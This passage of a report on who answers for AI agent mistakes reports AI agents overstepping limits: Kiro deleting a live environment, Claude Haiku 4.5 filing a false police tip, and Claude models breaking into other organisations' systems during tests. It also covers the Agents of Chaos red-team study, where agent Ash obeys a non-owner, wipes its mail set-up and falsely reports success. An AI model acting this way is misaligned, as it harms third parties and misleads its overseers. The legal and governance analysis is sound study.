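| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
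| Approval | No second person approved the change, as one normally would | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Other incidents | An earlier one involved another AI tool | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both describe an engineer with too much access, and Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment. The disagreement about the second incident may also be partly about wording. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that a second incident did occur.

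Amazon has not said which user made the error. It could be the engineer who ran Kiro, or whoever set up a role with more access than expected. Managers may also have contributed. According to the Financial Times, the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked this closely. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If that is right, the people who set the permissions and the target could have foreseen them.

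After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained its staff. The Decoder argues that these measures fit poorly with the claim of simple user error. They are consistent with an error in access settings, but they also show that AWS had lacked a safeguard against one engineer's mistake, which the company was responsible for providing.

AWS had already written an internal postmortem, but neither account includes how long it took to connect the outage to Kiro. Amazon explained the outage publicly only after the press report. The company says it received no customer inquiries about the outage, so it may have seen no reason to explain it sooner.

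#### The disputed approval rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had a series of outages, one lasting nearly six hours. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note to staff from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge. He wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that the outages were unrelated to AWS. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

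*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites two other news reports. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

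Treadwell's note may have announced a rule that Amazon never adopted, or described one that already existed. Outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the rule. Amazon has confirmed only one change to approvals, the peer review at AWS, which applies whether or not an engineer uses AI.

Whoever should have corrected the outdated wiki page is also part of the chain of responsibility, though they had probably never thought of it as a safety document. An experienced engineer might have known to ignore the page, but the AI tool used it as a source. An old version of the retailer's returns policy could mislead the refund agent in the same way. Marsh should find out which documents the agent reads and who keeps each one up to date.

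### Anthropic's false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia Police Department website about unsolved murders. It posed as a witness who had seen someone matching a description near the scene. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages.

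Somebody at Anthropic gave the model access to live websites with a list of bans, each covering a risk that somebody had thought of. The instructions banned the model from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, typing in personal data, and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages, would have ruled out the tip even if nobody had foreseen a murder inquiry.

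#### How long it took

| Event | Date | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| The model submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 83 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of the delay was in detection. A rule requiring Anthropic to notify the police on the day it found the tip would have shortened it by only nine days.

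The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They said their system had flagged it as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators, but did not explain why. A detective who received it in July might have spent weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

#### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local agency websites. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

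Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police chose to identify themselves. The dates on which Anthropic found the tip and told the police about it come from the police statement, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) covered on the day of the report. Withholding names is a reasonable precaution, but it means outsiders must rely on Anthropic's own judgement that the other cases did little harm.

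*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives and that the department told the company to strengthen its safeguards. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. The suspension goes much further than adding forms to the list of bans, and it also protects websites from mistakes nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic answered for the incident as an organisation, and the public record does not identify the employee who approved the instructions or owned the test.

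#### An earlier search that missed a case

Anthropic had already struggled to find incidents in its own records. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what the model read and did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the real internet.

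The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. At that scale the company probably had to use one of its own models for the review, but work for an outside body had exposed the gap in the first search.

Anthropic published these results on 9 September and discovered the false tip 19 days later. The wider search was for break-ins, so it could easily have missed a form on a public website. A company can keep every log and still miss an incident if nobody thinks to look for that kind of mistake.

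### Agents of Chaos, a test deployment

Companies rarely publish full records of an incident, but researchers can. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents for other people to attack, so their cases are test results, not accidents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source system that Nguyen and colleagues had also examined. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine and had an email account and a memory that lasted between conversations.

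Each agent had an owner, defined as the person who set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The study was designed to show that certain failures are possible, so it cannot show how common they are. People started most of the agents' actions, although the design allowed the agents to do much more on their own.

In one test, a researcher called Natalie gave a made-up password to Ash, an agent belonging to another researcher, Chris. She asked Ash to keep the password secret, then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email and eventually suggested resetting the whole email account. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its mail set-up, and Chris had to reinstall it by hand.

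The deletion did not even protect the secret. Ash reported that it had deleted the password, but Chris could still see the email in his account with the mail provider, because the agent had removed only the set-up on its own machine.

Ash stopped for approval before the drastic step, but it asked the wrong person. An approval checkpoint is useless if the agent accepts approval from whoever made the request. The retailer's payment system must therefore check that a clerk approved the refund. Otherwise, a customer could approve her own refund by writing "yes, go ahead".

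#### Who was responsible for the mail server

Shapira and colleagues could easily trace the action, because they had the full conversation and knew who owned the agent, but they found it hard to decide who was responsible. The provider shapes a model's behaviour through training, and the owner does so through instructions and permissions. The researchers ask who is responsible when the agent has to choose between its owner's interests and keeping another person's secret, and write that they do not have an answer.

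An agent called Jarvis refused to give a researcher a social security number from its owner's email, but released the number, along with bank details, when he asked for the whole message. The owner and his details were fictional. The researchers raise a similar question here: in a real case, would the person who requested the emails be responsible, or whoever created the agent without adequate safeguards?

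The question is easier to answer if accountability and blame can fall on different people. If the mail server had belonged to a company, Chris would have to explain why anyone who wrote to Ash could order a deletion. Natalie might deserve blame, since she approved the destruction of something that wasn't hers. The provider should explain why its model reported that the deletion had worked when it hadn't. One party's responsibility wouldn't excuse the other two, though a court might have trouble dividing the cost among them.

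### Human error and AI error

GeekWire described the argument over Kiro as being about who, or what, is responsible when something goes wrong. Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error", saying that a person could have made the same mistake. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made it, but in this case no person did.

"Human error" and "AI error" can both be right, because each describes part of what went wrong. According to the published accounts, somebody gave an engineer too much access, the engineer let Kiro work with it, no second person checked the change, and Kiro chose to delete the environment. If any of these had gone differently, the outage would probably not have happened.

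An engineer trying to prevent another outage needs to know the whole sequence of events. She might narrow the permissions, add a reviewer and test whether the agent deletes things too readily. But a director who wants somebody to explain the outage can only ask people, including those who decided to rely on the agent.

Evidence that the agent made a mistake can strengthen the case against the person who gave it access. If Kiro deletes live systems more often than engineers with the same permissions do, then treating it as an extension of the engineer was a misjudgement, and whoever made that rule should answer for it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures to check this against.

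The wording also depends on who is speaking. Amazon sells Kiro, so calling the incident "user error" protects its product. That label risks making an engineer the moral crumple zone for a system that others designed. Some of the employees who spoke to the Financial Times were sceptical of AI tools and of the push to use them, so they had a reason to emphasise the tool's role.

Sometimes "user error" is the fair description. An engineer who knows the rule about second approvals, has time to follow it and deliberately avoids it should answer for that choice. Amazon's account does not establish that anything like this happened.

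### What a blame-free review can do

Many technology companies investigate incidents with a blame-free review, in which people describe what they did without fear of punishment, so that the company gets accurate facts. An engineer who expects to be dismissed has a reason to say that her permissions were normal, or to keep quiet about a near miss. If she can speak safely, the company may learn that 30 colleagues have the same excessive access.

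Such a review also discourages people from stopping at the first mistake they find. Amazon says its Correction of Error process covers incidents whether or not they affect customers. That is a good rule, because the same misconfigured role might do little harm in one region and a lot in another.

But a private meeting of engineers may have no power to impose consequences, and it cannot compensate a customer. The participants also rely on the document they are given. If the Financial Times is right that someone deleted the reference to AI before the March meeting, engineers who had not seen the first version might not have known to discuss AI.

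A blame-free review can also leave nobody responsible for fixing the problem. A company can prevent this by assigning each repair to a named person with a deadline, and by having that person present the results to a director who was not part of the review. The company should say in advance what the protection from blame does not cover, such as hiding evidence or deliberately bypassing a control. The protection should apply equally to clerks and managers, because clerks will soon notice if only managers receive it.

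After the footwear fault, the retailer could ask its compliance officer to run the review so that Marsh would not be examining her own decisions. The clerk who noticed two pairs of worn shoes could explain why she had not reported them. Marsh would then tell the director what she would change, and the director could ask why she had not changed it sooner.

The review should record how long the retailer took to discover the fault and, separately, how long it then took to first notify anyone affected. Customers who received too much money may not need a notice. If the agent had refused valid claims, the retailer should write to those customers, including the ones who never complained. A promise to write within a week of finding the fault would be worth making, but it would not help customers much if the retailer took 72 days to find it.

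### The incidents compared

"Not public" in the table means that the published accounts discussed here do not give the answer.

| | Replit, July 2025 | AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Anthropic's police tip, July 2026 | Ash in *Agents of Chaos*, a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted the access | Replit's product allowed it; Lemkin used the agent on his project | Engineers let Kiro act; who set up the role is not public | Anthropic; the employee is not public | The research team and the owner |
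| Named owner | Lemkin for the application; nobody named at Replit | Not public | Not public | Chris |
| How someone traced the action | Lemkin saw it in his own session | Internal postmortem; details not public | Anthropic found it and told the police | Conversation logs and the owner's mailbox |
| How long that took | Found while he was still working on the project | Not public; press report after two months | 72 days to find, 9 more to tell the police | Exact time not given |
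| Who accepted responsibility | The chief executive, for the company | Amazon blamed user error and named nobody | Anthropic reported it as a company; no individual named | The researchers left the question open |
| What changed | Separate development and live databases; work on a planning mode | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems; staff training | No live web access in internal evaluations | The owner reinstalled the mail set-up |

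## What the law says when an AI acted on its own

Replit, Amazon and Anthropic could choose how much responsibility to accept publicly, but when a customer sues, a court or tribunal decides. An early case in which a company blamed its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not consider claims after the journey. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full fare and applied well within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had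 used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission". People have since quoted "separate legal entity" as the airline's words, but the phrase is Rivers's summary of its argument.

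Rivers replied that a chatbot is just part of the website, and that the company is responsible for everything on it. He then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another.

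Some theorists would expect more of the customer. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whoever accepts an output is responsible for accepting it. He holds an agent's owner ultimately responsible for the agent, but the end user ultimately responsible for choosing to use the service. That may suit engineers who connect programs and can test them, but Moffatt could not test the chatbot and had no reason to doubt it.

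### What a small claim can establish

The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares, for a total of 812.02 with interest and fees. This online body resolves certain claims of up to 5,000 dollars, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Its decisions do not bind other courts. Rivers decided the case on written submissions without a hearing, and Moffatt had no lawyer.

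Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never submitted as evidence, so a company that submits its terms might do better. It also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers did not say what reasonable care would have involved. A company that could show how it tested and corrected its chatbot could make an argument that he did not have to consider.

The chatbot only gave information, whereas an AI agent can also act on it, but Rivers's main point does not depend on the technology. If the refund agent tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat when the limit is 30, the retailer would struggle to explain why she should have known better.

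### California's ban on one excuse

California has since ruled out the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The wording covers the company that trained the model, the vendor that built a product on it, and the deployer.

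The section expressly leaves other defences open, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. Suppose a Californian customer asks to return a kettle that sparks. The retailer's agent refuses and tells her the kettle is safe, and it burns her. The retailer could not defend itself by saying the agent invented the advice. It could still argue that she would have kept using the kettle anyway, that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, or that the kettle's manufacturer was mostly to blame. She would also have to prove the rest of her case, such as that the retailer had been careless.

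The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with the now-banned defence that an AI acted on its own, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The law therefore probably changes the outcome of few cases, though it saves claimants from having to answer the argument. The state's Chamber of Commerce and the industry group Technet feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

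Courts may still have trouble separating the defence the law bans, that the agent acted on its own, from one it allows, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. A good lawyer can recast the first as the second. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had warned in *AB 316* (2025) that courts may struggle with foreseeability when a system behaves unpredictably, and the final law leaves them to resolve that problem.

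A company's own records can affect this defence. If Marsh counts how often clerks reverse the agent's refusals, the retailer can hardly claim later that wrong refusals were unforeseeable. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that she did not count, but without such records the retailer would struggle to prove that it took reasonable care, and it would find its faults later.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

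Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets duties for deployers of high-risk AI systems that apply before anything goes wrong. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

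These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Refunds are not on the list, so the refund agent would probably not fall under Article 26, even if the retailer sold to customers in the EU. Software that screened the retailer's job applicants normally would. The retailer could still use the article as a standard for its clerks. By that standard, they have the authority to reject a large refund but lack support if a supervisor complains about every delay.

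Article 26 does not require a company to name a person who answers for the decision to use an AI system. The company could comply by training a few reviewers and giving them the power to intervene. The company must assign these reviewers, and it would pay any fine for failing to do so.

### Software as a product

The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers compensation, mainly from manufacturers, for damage caused by defective products. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

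Under the directive, a court can also order a manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects that come from its later updates, which matters for an agent whose vendor replaces the model every few months.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a customer could not use it to recover a £20 refund that the agent wrongly refused. The burned customer might be able to use it if she lived in the EU, but her simplest claim would be against the kettle's maker.

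### Can a vendor be liable for its customers' decisions?

Moffatt's case and AB 316 leave open how a deployer and its vendor should share the blame. The main American case on this is *Mobley v. Workday*. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

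Mobley's case depends on an older legal meaning of "agent", a person or company that acts on behalf of another. The alleged agent is the company Workday, not its software. American law against discrimination at work applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, so Workday can be directly liable if employers handed part of their hiring to it.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. A practice has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Lin found that, on the facts Mobley alleged, Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet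 would be a mere tool. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), Lin was also concerned that companies could otherwise escape liability by handing hiring over to somebody else or to AI.

#### Where the case stands

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants across the country to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that it processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 22 June 2026, she rejected most of Workday's objections to newly amended claims (Fellows, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, 2026). One of these claims is that the software may use employment gaps as a stand-in for disability. In July, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that Workday could not appeal on the age claim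 before the case ends.

Lin has so far decided only that the claims are plausible enough to continue. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or whether Workday was the employers' agent.

Chang argues that the theory holds even though employers cannot see how Workday's software ranks people. An agent must be under its principal's control, but Chang says the right to control is enough, even if nobody uses it. An employer can switch off features, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. This argument makes sense for a vendor that rejects applicants by itself. It is harder to apply if a recruiter makes the final choice. Chang would then look at how often recruiters depart from the recommendation, because if they almost never do, the vendor is in effect deciding.

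As with the clerks' override rate, rare disagreement does not prove that nobody checked, so a court would also need to know how the recruiters reviewed the applications.

Chang also cites the agreement between Lin's orders, California's employment regulations of October 2025 and the latest version of Mobley's complaint as support for the theory. The regulations are good evidence because their definition of an agent covers people who carry out an employer's traditional functions through automated systems, but the complaint isn't, because Mobley's lawyers had a strong incentive to adopt a theory the judge had already accepted.

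#### When the user makes the decision

In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question, received a false answer, and recognised within about an hour and a half that it was false. Chang distinguishes the case from *Mobley* by who had the power to decide. The journalist judged the answer himself, whereas employers had allegedly left the judgement to Workday. This is Chang's interpretation, and the two courts were applying different laws.

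Chang's distinction suggests that a vendor takes on more risk as its product makes more of the decision. But *Mobley* depends on the words "any agent" in particular statutes, so it would not make the refund agent's vendor liable to a customer who was wrongly refused £20. The case could matter if the agent refused disabled customers more often than others and the relevant law also covered companies acting for a shop.

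### What the contract decides

If a court holds the retailer liable to a customer, the retailer may still be able to recover the money from its vendor. Their contract can include an indemnity, a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims. Chang considers this the normal way to divide the risk, and notes that Workday negotiates such terms with its more than 10,000 large customers. Smaller customers may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

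Suppose the refund agent's vendor promises to cover losses from "defects in the service", up to the retailer's annual fee of £60,000. After the footwear fault, the retailer blames the vendor's new model and claims its £12,600 loss. The vendor replies that the model followed the retailer's vague instructions. Both arguments are plausible, and the contract does not define "defect". The retailer would be in a stronger position if the contract required the vendor to give notice of every new model and let the retailer test it first.

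An indemnity also covers only the losses it describes. A promise to pay when a third party sues would not cover the footwear fault, because the retailer overpaid its customers and none of them will sue.

Contracts can also affect who has the evidence. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in *Mobley* refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that the judge found Workday did not control the data because customers own it under Workday's standard agreement. The applicants may now have to demand it from the employers, so an employer can incur costs from a lawsuit even if nobody has sued it. The law firm SGR's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* also warns of joint liability and of disputes over who must indemnify whom.

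### Dogs, foxes and wolves

A contract does not help an injured stranger who cannot tell whose AI agent caused the harm. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, starts from that problem in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). He has worked with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph on what he calls the Canine Agentic Framework, which sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how closely they are tied to a responsible party who can control them.

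| Animal | Responsible owner | Danger | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Yes | Low | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pitbull | Yes | High | Military AI |
| Fox | No | Low | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | No | High | An agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock suggests different rules for each kind. A bank's website could turn away any agent that lacks a credential identifying its owner, the equivalent of a dog collar. A shop could let agents browse but not buy. Although his four categories are his own, he is also researching the Charter of the Forest, an English law of 1217, as an example of how people once regulated animals that differed in size and danger.

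#### The refund agent as a dog

The refund agent clearly has an owner, so it counts as a dog under the framework. Its danger is harder to rate. Weinstock says access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, which would make this one a pitbull. But Marsh's grant limits what the agent can pay without approval, and nearly all the financial risk falls on the retailer. To a customer, the agent is closer to a Pomeranian, since the worst it usually does is refuse her a £20 refund. The framework does not specify whose losses count or where low danger ends.

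The comparison with animals is more useful for agents that people have abandoned. Weinstock compares an agent that keeps running after its task has ended to a stray dog. The refund agent would fit that description if Marsh and Reeve both left and nobody switched it off. The retailer would still be legally responsible for it, as it would be for a delivery van it had forgotten to service.

Most agents that seem to have no owner probably do have one. Somebody presumably set up the agent that spread the rumours, even if its victim could not find out who. Weinstock expects that some agents will eventually sit under so many layers of other agents that nobody can connect them to a person. That may happen, but when an owner exists and is unknown, the law needs better tracing. An agent that truly had no owner would need new law, and Weinstock mentions legal personhood or a form of incorporation, so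 that somebody could sue the agent itself.

#### What animal law adds

Existing animal law sets out when owners must pay for harm their animals cause. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a pet wolf that escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens. Under traditional common law, the owner has to pay for the chickens even if the wolf had always been tame. Weinstock's wolf is different because it has no owner to sue.

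*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 in a similar way. A court would decide who kept the agent and whether it belonged to a dangerous kind. If it did, the keeper would pay damages regardless of fault. The paper points out that if agents misbehave rarely and at random, a user may not know that her agent is dangerous. Marsh could not claim to be unaware of ordinary mistakes, because she knew from the trial how often to expect them.

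### Strict liability and negligence

A wolf's owner is strictly liable for harm it does, which means she must pay however careful she was. Under negligence, she would pay only if she had failed to take reasonable care. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that courts usually reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and many defective-product cases.

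Many of the refund agent's mistakes raise neither question. The table shows, in simplified form, who would pay under law like Britain's.

| Mistake | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Pays for worn shoes | The retailer, unless it can recover the money from the customer or the vendor |
| Refuses a refund for faulty goods | The retailer, which owes the refund whether or not it was careful |
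| Promises a longer return period than the policy allows | The retailer, if the customer reasonably relied on the promise |
| Tells a customer that a dangerous kettle is safe | The retailer if it was careless, and perhaps the kettle's manufacturer |

The choice between the two rules matters most in the kettle case. Suppose the agent saves the retailer £30,000 a year compared with clerks, but its advice causes £50,000 more in injuries, even after every reasonable check. Under negligence, the retailer keeps the agent and the injured customers bear the £50,000. Under strict liability, the retailer pays for the injuries, so it goes back to clerks. A company facing strict liability has to consider whether to use an agent at all, while negligence mainly makes it consider which checks a court would expect.

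#### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability for AI alone could encourage organisations to use people even where an AI agent would cause less harm. Suppose a retailer's clerks would cause £40,000 of injuries a year and an agent would cause £20,000, but a court would find carelessness in only a quarter of the clerks' cases. The retailer would pay £10,000 if it used clerks and the full £20,000 if it used the agent.

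*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) raises another objection, that strict liability assumes someone can control the danger. A retailer cannot retrain the model it rents, but it can restrict what the agent may say about safety or send every message that mentions sparks to a clerk. That is probably enough control to justify holding the retailer liable, though it would be unfair to hold a clerk liable who can do neither. British law on self-driving vehicles makes a similar distinction. According to the think tank interface, it protects users who have no effective control and shifts responsibility towards manufacturers and software developers.

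#### Objections to negligence

To prove negligence, the injured customer has to show what the retailer should have done differently, but the retailer and its vendor have all the records. Courts also have few established standards for careful use of an agent. Some scholars conclude that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for existing law. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) calls this view technological exceptionalism, the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive.

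*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) addresses part of the problem with objective standards. An AI program has no intentions in the human sense, so a law that depends on intention could leave nobody liable. A court can instead compare what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done. In the kettle case, it could ask whether the retailer ever tested the agent on complaints about dangerous goods.

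Deciding how high to set the standard is harder. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on the law on human agents to suggest that an agent built for a particular field should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Customers would reasonably expect more of a specialised refund agent than of a general chatbot. But the paper warns that large developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to companies with less money and weaker safety work.

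Negligence with easier access to evidence seems the better rule for most business agents, including the refund agent, because it treats them much like the employees they replace. Strict liability is more suitable where a single mistake could kill someone or do so much damage that no check could make the risk acceptable.

### The company pays, but who explains?

None of this shows a customer which person at the company made the decision. The ruling in Moffatt's case does not identify the employee who approved the chatbot or whoever was supposed to keep its answers up to date, and Air Canada could pay the 812.02 dollars without finding out who they were.

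Courts often have good reason not to hold individual employees liable. Employers normally pay for their employees' negligence at work, because they have more money and chose how to organise the job. In *Mobley*, Workday relied on an earlier appeal ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable for discrimination under the same laws. Chang explains that the earlier court was concerned about employees with limited resources. Judge Lin found that that concern did not apply to a company like Workday.

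A lawsuit can make it harder for the named person to explain what happened. After the kettle burns the customer, the retailer's lawyers may tell Marsh not to write anything down, and any settlement may be confidential. In *Mobley*, the judge let Workday withhold its internal bias tests from the applicants because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

The retailer should therefore keep Marsh's routine checks separate from any investigation that its lawyers run. Marsh can then show the director what she knew about the agent before the accident and what she did about it, even while the lawyers dispute whether the retailer owes the customer anything. If she ignored three earlier complaints about unsafe advice, the director can remove her as owner without waiting for a judgment. In most industries the employer decides on such consequences, though financial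 regulators can also penalise a manager personally.

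## Personal accountability of managers in financial firms

When a British bank breaks the rules, its regulators can fine both the bank and the manager who ran the part of the business where it happened. They do this under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when executives could often escape blame by saying that a committee had decided or that nobody had told them.

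Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

### How the regime works

A firm decides which senior manager is responsible for each area, such as lending or technology. It sends the regulator a statement of each manager's responsibilities, and the regulator must approve the manager before they take up the role. The "certification" half of the regime covers less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as mortgage advisers. The firm itself must certify each year that they are fit for their jobs.

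The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the regulators can act against a senior manager on two grounds: failing to take the steps they could reasonably expect of her to prevent a breach in her area, and breaking their code of conduct. The code also requires her to take reasonable steps to control the business effectively and keep it within the rules.

If a breach occurs in a manager's area, the regulator must prove that she fell short of the standard required of her before it can hold her responsible. Parliament originally planned to presume that the manager was responsible unless she could show otherwise, but it dropped the idea in 2016. The regulator can fine a manager who fell short, criticise her publicly or ban her from the industry. She can go to prison if she makes a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail.

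At a bank, Helen Marsh would probably be too junior to count as a senior manager. She could still own the refund agent, but somebody above her, perhaps the chief operating officer, would answer to the regulator for the area the agent belongs to.

### The TSB fine

In April 2018, TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its computer systems from a platform run by Lloyds, its former owner, to a new one. The move disrupted all 550 branches as well as online, mobile and telephone banking, and some problems lasted for months. Five years later, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. TSB had relied on a supplier's word about a system it had not built, as a company does when it rents an AI model, although this case involved outsourced technology and not AI.

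According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, an IT company in the same group, which built and ran the new platform.

About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter saying it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS relied partly on its suppliers' confirmations, which included caveats. The PRA called parts of this assurance "forward looking statements of good intention". Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' confirmations critically. In the memo recommending the move, he wrote one paragraph saying that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter. The board's papers did not include the letter.

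The PRA also criticised Abarca's earlier conduct. TSB had moved a few services ahead of the main migration, and each move had run into problems. Abarca did not make sure that the bank then formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the main migration.

The PRA accepts that he was instrumental in postponing the migration from its original date in November 2017, and that he did not intend to go ahead before the bank was ready. It still found his conduct "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. It set the fine at £116,600 and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. According to the Bank of England, TSB had paid the two regulators a joint penalty of £48.65 million, about 600 times his fine.

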